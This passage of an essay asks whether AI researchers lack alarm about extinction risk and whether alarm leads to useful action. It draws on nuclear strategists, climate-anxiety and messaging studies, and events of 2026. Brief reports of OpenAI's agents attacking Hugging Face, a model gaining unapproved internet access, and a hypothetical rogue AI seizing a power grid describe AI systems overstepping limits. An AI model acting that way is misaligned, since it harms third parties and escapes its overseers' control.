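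AI researchers also have a vocabulary of this kind. "My p(doom) is 15%" is much easier to say over lunch than "I think there is about one chance in seven that someone will build a machine that kills my daughter." After years of using the first sentence, a researcher may picture the event as little as Cohn did, without believing in it any less.

People can be calm and still face reality. A surgeon whose hands shook at the thought of the patient's children would be a worse surgeon, and nobody in the operating theatre thinks a steady surgeon doesn't care whether the patient lives. We trust this calm because the surgeon also checks the equipment, reacts at once to unexpected bleeding, and goes over the case with colleagues if the patient dies. Outside the theatre, the surgeon can also tell the family plainly that the patient may not survive.

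Cohn had trouble with that change of language. When she asked her questions in plain English, the experts treated her as ignorant or simpleminded. After she adopted their terms, she struggled to express her own concerns, or even to keep them in mind. Someone who stays composed in order to work should be able to stop when the work doesn't require it. To find out whether an AI researcher is composed or indifferent, we could ask them to describe, without technical terms, what the 15% case would be like for the people in it. We could also watch what they do when something goes wrong. Composed people keep their voices down but change what they are doing, as a surgeon does when bleeding starts, while indifferent people carry on as before.

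The comparison is too favourable to AI developers in one respect. The surgeon didn't cause the illness, the patient agreed to the operation, and surgeons have a record of similar operations that worked. If a surgeon expected an operation to kill one patient in seven, and the patients had never agreed to it, composure wouldn't be enough to justify going ahead.

### A town that knew

The sociologist Kari Norgaard found people managing their concern without any professional training. She spent about a year in a Norwegian community of some 14,000 people, which she calls Bygdaby. *Living in Denial* (Norgaard, 2011) describes the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001, when the first snow came two months late, the lake ice was too poor for fishing, and the ski industry had to pay for a great deal of artificial snow.

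The people of Bygdaby knew about global warming and said it troubled them. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an excerpt from her book, Norgaard quotes a woman named Vigdis, who often felt afraid, but only if she sat down and thought about it. Kjersti, a teacher, told Norgaard, "We live in one way, and we think in another," and called this a skill. Norgaard calls the result a double reality, in which people kept what they knew about the climate apart from their everyday lives.

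Norgaard drew on the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, who argued that people learn from those around them what to notice and what to ignore. For example, we learn not to stare at a stranger's scar, and eventually this takes no effort. In Norgaard's view, a whole community can learn to overlook a danger through the same kind of tact.

This differs from Princeton, where students misjudged one another in a way that the true figures could have corrected. In Bygdaby, neighbors could know that they were all worried and still feel that they shouldn't discuss it at dinner, so publishing a survey of the town's opinions might change very little.

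Norgaard's fieldwork can't establish that the community caused the silence. Some of her conversations suggest a private motive. One man held his hands in front of his eyes as he explained that people want to protect themselves a bit, and a student named Ingrid thought many people felt they couldn't do anything about it anyway. If each person had avoided the subject for private reasons, the town would have been just as quiet. Researchers could test this by following people who moved away. If they started discussing the climate once they lived among people who did, their earlier silence probably came from the people around them.

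### Pay and reputation

People can also have practical reasons to seem calm. The experts Cohn met had good funding and access to powerful politicians, and lecturers at the workshop kept mentioning what they had told President Kennedy. Anyone who used the word "peace" risked being taken for a "soft-headed activist." The experts had reason to keep any fears to themselves without being ordered to, because those who voiced them lost their standing as experts.

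Cohn also mentions interviews in which Steven Kull found that some nuclear strategists knew at some level that their models didn't match the real world. They said they used the models because "other people" believed in them, but couldn't tell Kull who those people were. If many strategists felt this way, they may have been deferring to believers who didn't exist.

Money affects what employees of AI companies say in public. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. In 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting there, refused even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the reports.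 That June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks, and the four who still worked at OpenAI signed it anonymously.

These cases show that some people at AI companies were more worried than they could comfortably say, but not how many. They are also better evidence about public criticism than about mood. Hubinger has publicly given a probability of extinction above 10% and kept his job at Anthropic, so at least one company tolerates employees stating alarming numbers. Showing fear may be riskier for an employee. Someone who says "10%" in a meeting sounds rigorous, but may be left out of the next one if they say it in tears.

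Colleagues can also push concern upward. At an organization that exists to warn about AI, a researcher who said the risk was 1% would be questioning everyone's work, including their own. Some of the gloom in such places may come from wanting to fit in, like the cheerfulness elsewhere. Researchers who move between the two kinds of organization would be worth interviewing, since they have read much the same arguments in both.

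### Looking for hidden concern

If AI researchers are hiding their concern from colleagues, it should appear in a questionnaire, where colleagues can't see the answers. But few of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan et al. named existential risk as their main worry, a result that Karanam, a member of the survey team, contrasts with the headlines about doom. Fear of looking hysterical is a poor explanation for such a low figure, since they weren't speaking in front of colleagues. Many of them may worry about extinction as well as something else, but most don't seem to be suppressing terror about it.

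Some people may not trust a promise of anonymity. Survey researchers can get around this with a list experiment, which hides each person's answer even from the people running the survey. Suppose they divide 1,000 AI researchers at random into two groups of 500:

1. The first group reads four ordinary statements, such as "I have changed jobs in the last three years," and reports only *how many* are true.
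2. The second group reads the same four statements and a fifth, "I am often frightened that AI will kill people I love."
3. If the first group's average is 1.8 and the second group's is 2.2, about 40% of the second group must have counted the fifth statement.

In this invented example, if only 15% admitted to this fear when asked directly, about 25% would be hiding it. With groups of this size, the 40% estimate could easily be off by 12 percentage points either way, so the method would detect widespread hidden fear but could miss a small amount.

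The survey should also test for pluralistic ignorance by asking the researchers to guess their colleagues' answers and then telling some of them the true figures. In 1998 Christine Schroeder and Deborah Prentice reported that new students who had discussed their misperceptions about drinking drank less several months later than students who had discussed responsible decision-making. If AI researchers spoke more openly after learning how many of their colleagues were frightened, their earlier silence must have been at least partly social.

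Surveys can miss a worry that people have learned not to think about. On an ordinary day, Vigdis would have truthfully said she didn't feel afraid. To find such a worry, researchers would have to give people time to think about the danger and then ask again, or look at what they do in private. An AI researcher who is cheerful at work might talk about AI with a spouse late at night or quietly give money to safety research, which someone who wasn't worried would have little reason to do.

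People who leave AI companies provide another test. If they sound much more worried within days of leaving, they were probably worried before, since little about AI will have changed in that time. If their alarm grows slowly over the following year, the cause is more likely to be new colleagues or new evidence. But people who leave over safety are probably more worried than those who stay, so we can't infer from their private fears how many of the colleagues who stayed feel the same.

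## Whether more alarm leads to better action

People who complain about a missing mood usually assume the mood would do some good. Muehlhauser was grateful that Musk felt the danger from AI "in his bones" and was trying to do something about it. Few people have been as visibly alarmed and had as much money to spend on the problem, so Musk's record is a natural place to begin.

### What Musk did about it

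Muehlhauser discussed Musk's response, which was to found Neuralink, a company meant to connect brains to computers. Musk's reasoning was "If you can't beat it, join it." Muehlhauser believed Musk's ultimate purpose was to avert an AI catastrophe. He doubted that brain implants could do it, but was glad Musk was trying.

One reader objected that Muehlhauser did not mention OpenAI, which Musk helped found in 2015. The reader thought that adding another AI developer made it harder for developers to coordinate, and that OpenAI had gone on to make AI more capable while driving away its original safety team. *Consider chilling out in 2028* extends the complaint to the people who had raised the alarm. It says the main contribution of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with roots in the AI risk community, was arguably to help inspire Musk to create OpenAI. Musk later left OpenAI and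 started a rival company.

We can't tell whether OpenAI increased the risk overall. Google was already working on advanced AI and would have continued, and OpenAI showed the public and governments what was coming when it released ChatGPT in 2022. But Musk clearly couldn't tell from his fear which response would help. He warned Congress, funded brain implants and helped to start OpenAI, and all three would count in his favor on a missing mood test.

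### Gloomy messages about the climate

Researchers have tested the effects of alarm most thoroughly in studies of climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 methods of persuasion or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One method used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to produce negative emotions.

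| Outcome | Most effective method | Effect of the gloomy messages |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Making it feel closer: 2.3 points | Smaller than 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | Writing to a child who would read the letter in the future: 2.6 points | No loss on average, but less support among people with low or moderate belief |
| Willingness to share climate information | Gloomy messages: 12.1% more sharing | 12.1% more sharing |
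| Pages of work to plant trees (0 to 8) | None beat the control group | Fewer pages |

The last task took effort. People searched through numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one tree for every page completed. Gloom made people more willing to pass on a tip about eating less meat, but it seems to have made them do less of this tedious work.

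Perhaps the messages made the problem look so large that planting a tree seemed pointless. Vlasceanu and colleagues consider this, but they also found that the methods that reduced tree planting took the longest, so people who had already spent several minutes on the survey may just have wanted to finish. After the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other methods increased planting, but the gloomy messages still did not. People who were willing to share information also planted more trees, so there was no sign that sharing had replaced the harder work of planting. About half the participants completed all eight pages, so the task could not have recorded any extra effort from them.

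A different frightening exercise did better in a later American experiment. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 exercises on 7,624 adults. Some participants imagined themselves living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. They reported more fear and anger than the control group, and the exercise increased intentions to act more than any other. Writing a letter to a child was nearly as effective, and it made people feel hopeful and determined as well as angry.

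Imagining a *good* future did not significantly increase intentions. This result counts somewhat against *Consider chilling out in 2028*, which argues that people worried about AI would do better to aim for a shared positive vision than to concentrate on avoiding doom.

However, Sinclair and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and it is easy to intend something without doing it. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter written as if from the future, in some cases by their own child. The letters made parents feel more concern for future generations, which is something like the missing mood. But they had no detectable effect on the parents' support for climate policies or on how much they gave to an environmental charity.

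### Whether anxious people do more

An experiment can frighten people for a few minutes, but Muehlhauser was describing a concern that someone lives with for years. Surveys of climate anxiety come closer to measuring that kind of lasting concern.

*How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 20 studies of 34,206 people in total and found a correlation of 0.24 between anxiety and action. If both follow a bell curve, about 58% of people with above-average anxiety would also take above-average action, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was higher for public action, such as activism (0.36), than for private action (0.22). This difference is mildly encouraging for AI, where private action can do very little. But results varied so much between studies that the true correlation in a new one could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61.

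A larger analysis by Clara Kühner and colleagues covered 94 studies and 170,000 people in 27 countries. According to Giving Compass, it also found that people with more climate anxiety took more climate action and had lower wellbeing. The correlation between climate anxiety and wellbeing is about −0.3, so anxiety is at least as closely related to low wellbeing as to action.

According to Carbon Brief's *What is climate anxiety?*, Kühner and colleagues found that people who regularly deal with information about climate change, such as climate scientists and journalists, are among the groups more likely to be anxious. Regular contact with the subject doesn't seem to have calmed them as it calmed Cohn among the nuclear strategists.

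None of this shows that anxiety makes people act. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, based on a British survey, concludes that anxiety may encourage people to act. *Examining the relationship between ecological anxiety and pro-environmental behavior* points out that acting could instead make people more anxious, because those who get involved may discover how little one person can do.

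Another problem is that anxiety questionnaires can also measure motivation to act, and motivated people can be expected to do more. In *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students*, an analysis of American data, the part of the anxiety scale that best predicted action was "behavioral engagement," which measures this motivation. The parts that measure distress, which is what an observer of missing moods looks for, predicted action weakly or not at all, depending on the statistical model.

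Very strong anxiety may reduce action. *When climate anxiety motivates versus paralyzes* reports that among 1,205 Dutch participants, action increased with anxiety up to a point and then declined. The participants were a convenience sample, and a curve fitted to such data can turn downward mainly because of a few very anxious people. Still, the result fits the idea that some people are too overwhelmed to act.

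### Messages about AI

People who want the public to act on AI risk have started to test which messages work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and those about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Several of the researchers work for organizations that campaign or advise on AI policy, so they had a practical interest in finding a message that worked.

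A British trial produced a similar ranking. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The index ranks the subjects, but it doesn't show how many more people would act after reading about one than about another.

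People's reasons for acting also matter. Someone who opposes a data center because it uses too much water may accept one that uses less, which would do nothing about extinction. The post's author hopes that people who start with a nearby harm will come to care about the wider problem. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about catastrophe and warning about immediate harms. The post also describes experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends combining the two, based on focus groups held in July and August. The most persuasive message began with current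 problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes.

*Effective AI Outreach* reports a more optimistic result from a small pilot study. After about three minutes of reading about catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But the study relied on people's own reports of how they had changed, and people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher wants.

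### What it costs to stay alarmed

Robert, a reader of Muehlhauser's post, described how he became frightened of AI but ended up doing nothing about it. He harangued all his acquaintances, who put up with it and then ignored him. His wife was angry at his negativity, so he stopped talking about the subject to protect his relationships. He has young children and thought AI would probably kill them, but he could find nothing useful to do and decided to relax into "hedonistic fatalism."

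*Consider chilling out in 2028* compares two emergencies. If a house is on fire, frightening everyone inside makes sense. If it is sinking into quicksand over several decades, people can't stay in fight or flight that long, and if there is no way out, they will be exhausted as well as trapped. The author also thinks that years of frightening people have damaged the morals of those who worry about AI. Some came to believe that the end justified the means, misled others about the purpose of their projects, and treated outsiders with contempt. The author admits being at fault too. This is one insider's account, and such behavior also occurs in movements where nobody is afraid.

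Fear can also lead people to accept harsh remedies. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s because of overpopulation, but famine on that scale never came. Many governments and aid agencies shared his worry about overpopulation, and in the mid-1970s India sterilized about eight million people in a single year, many of them under coercion.

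The essayist's parents were told as children that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and they greeted later fears about overpopulation, the year 2000 computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012 with "Oh. Yep. This again." But the computer bug, unlike the baseless Mayan prophecy, was a real problem that programmers spent years fixing. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the reason may be that people acted on the warning.

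A warning can also be accurate even if the disaster never happens. If someone correctly says that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, nine times out of ten it won't. A generation that heard ten such accurate warnings, about unrelated disasters, would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing none of the disasters happen.

People learn to ignore alarms that are often false. Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk reported in 2013 that between 72% and 99% of alarms on hospital equipment are false, and that staff who hear too many alarms can become desensitized and miss real ones. The nurses know that a patient could die, so doubt about the danger doesn't explain their calm.

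The essay proposes that people reconsider their focus on doom if little has changed by 2028. One commenter objected that most people with short timelines expect the critical period between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 wouldn't prove them wrong. The objection is fair, but it means they would have to stay alarmed for another decade.

### The alarm of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 7, 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said that staff at OpenAI had not deeply internalized the stakes, and that staff at Anthropic understood the risks well but were locked in a race.

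Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a reply agreeing with Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If Marks is right, concern at Anthropic doesn't decline with experience, even if people appear calm.

The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says that hardly any news site or cable show ignored the story, and that politicians "have fallen over each other" to propose legislation. The column suggests that a warning of existential risk in Anthropic's leaked stock market prospectus might be "doom-bragging," a way of advertising how powerful the product is. It also argues that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as job losses, but Hoes and Gilardi looked for this effect and did not find it.

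Some people dismissed the warning, as the Indian Express did in an editorial that treated AI as one more threat among many. Other reactions were mixed. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would soon do but found the account disconcerting and plausible. The site criticized left-leaning readers who had reflexively dismissed the warning. It suggested they consider dangers they could picture, such as a rogue AI taking over the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid and locking everyone out.

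The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, found it odd that Coxon, a junior researcher, had set off a panic by repeating what Bostrom, Hawking and others had been saying for years. Ball thought the post might have pushed people who were already uneasy about how fast AI was advancing into alarm. Coxon had also given up a job to speak out, and the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier had made the danger easier to picture. The arguments had been available for at least a decade, so public alarm depended on much more than the strength of the evidence.

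It is tempting to credit the alarm with what the companies did next, but some of their steps came first:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; more than 1,300 AI company employees call for tools to slow automated AI development |
| August | OpenAI stops some training for two weeks |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one |
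| September 6 | Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI argues for slowing down |
| **September 7** | **Coxon resigns** |
| September 20 | OpenAI pauses its most capable models until October 1, after one gains limited internet access |
| October 8 | Yoshua Bengio urges safety researchers to leave the leading companies |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces that it has delayed training its next model |

Pachocki published his argument the day before Coxon resigned. Amodei's September call for a slowdown was partly a response to the July attack. Public alarm may have made such steps easier to defend, but the dates could also mean that the companies and the public were reacting to the same events. At the end of October, voters still ranked other issues first.

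### The mood of a period

In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) uses the term "existential mood" for the public feeling about extinction that prevails at a particular time. This mood arises from the answers people take for granted about whether human extinction is possible, how likely it is, whether it could happen soon, whether it is inevitable in the long run, and what could cause it.

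Torres thinks that for most of Western history nearly everyone considered humanity indestructible. Christians expected the world to end, but they expected people to survive and join God. This began to change in the 19th century. In the early 1850s, physicists realized that the second law of thermodynamics implied the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable. In 1903, Bertrand Russell wrote that human achievement would be buried under "the debris of a universe in ruins."

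Russell's readers could feel gloomy about the end but could do nothing about it, since it was inevitable and extremely distant. Coxon's readers heard that the end might come within a few years and that people could still prevent it, which gave them a reason to act as well as to worry. But Torres's history relies heavily on poets, scientists and philosophers, who may have been gloomier than their neighbors. The essay's title comes from a political scientist who told Torres around 2017 that every day felt like a funeral, which most people at the time would probably not have said.

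### When alarm helps

Alarm seems most useful when it is followed by a specific request. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares two protests from early 2026. About 300 people came to London for the largest demonstration yet by PauseAI, which campaigns about extinction, while a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The post concludes that extinction is a poor message for the public. But the protests also differed in what they asked for. The petition asked local officials for one thing they had the power to do, whereas no one can grant an international halt alone.

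In an example from the same post, three people from the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction message to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures publicly. ControlAI asked each parliamentarian for something they could do in an afternoon. Coxon asked AI researchers to consider what the next few years would "actually feel like" and to call for different conditions. Imagining those years resembles the exercise that worked best for Sinclair and colleagues, but the researchers would have to work out for themselves which conditions to demand and from whom.

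The research on frightening messages suggests that people also need to see how their action could plausibly lead to a safer outcome. Kaelthas, a reader of Muehlhauser's post, thought most people begin to care about the fate of mankind only when they believe they could make a difference, and that Musk cares because he has good reason to believe he could. On this view, it would be better to show a researcher a job in which they could reduce a 15% risk than to tell them to feel worse about it.

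Finally, alarm must not last longer than people can bear. An individual can manage this by following Soares's advice to save grimness for hard tasks. A society can use a short period of alarm to set up safeguards that keep working afterwards. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act followed, giving a regulator lasting powers over technology companies. The law has many critics, and children can get around its age checks. But Parliament has rejected calls to repeal it and continued to strengthen it, and the regulator can enforce it even after people stop being frightened.
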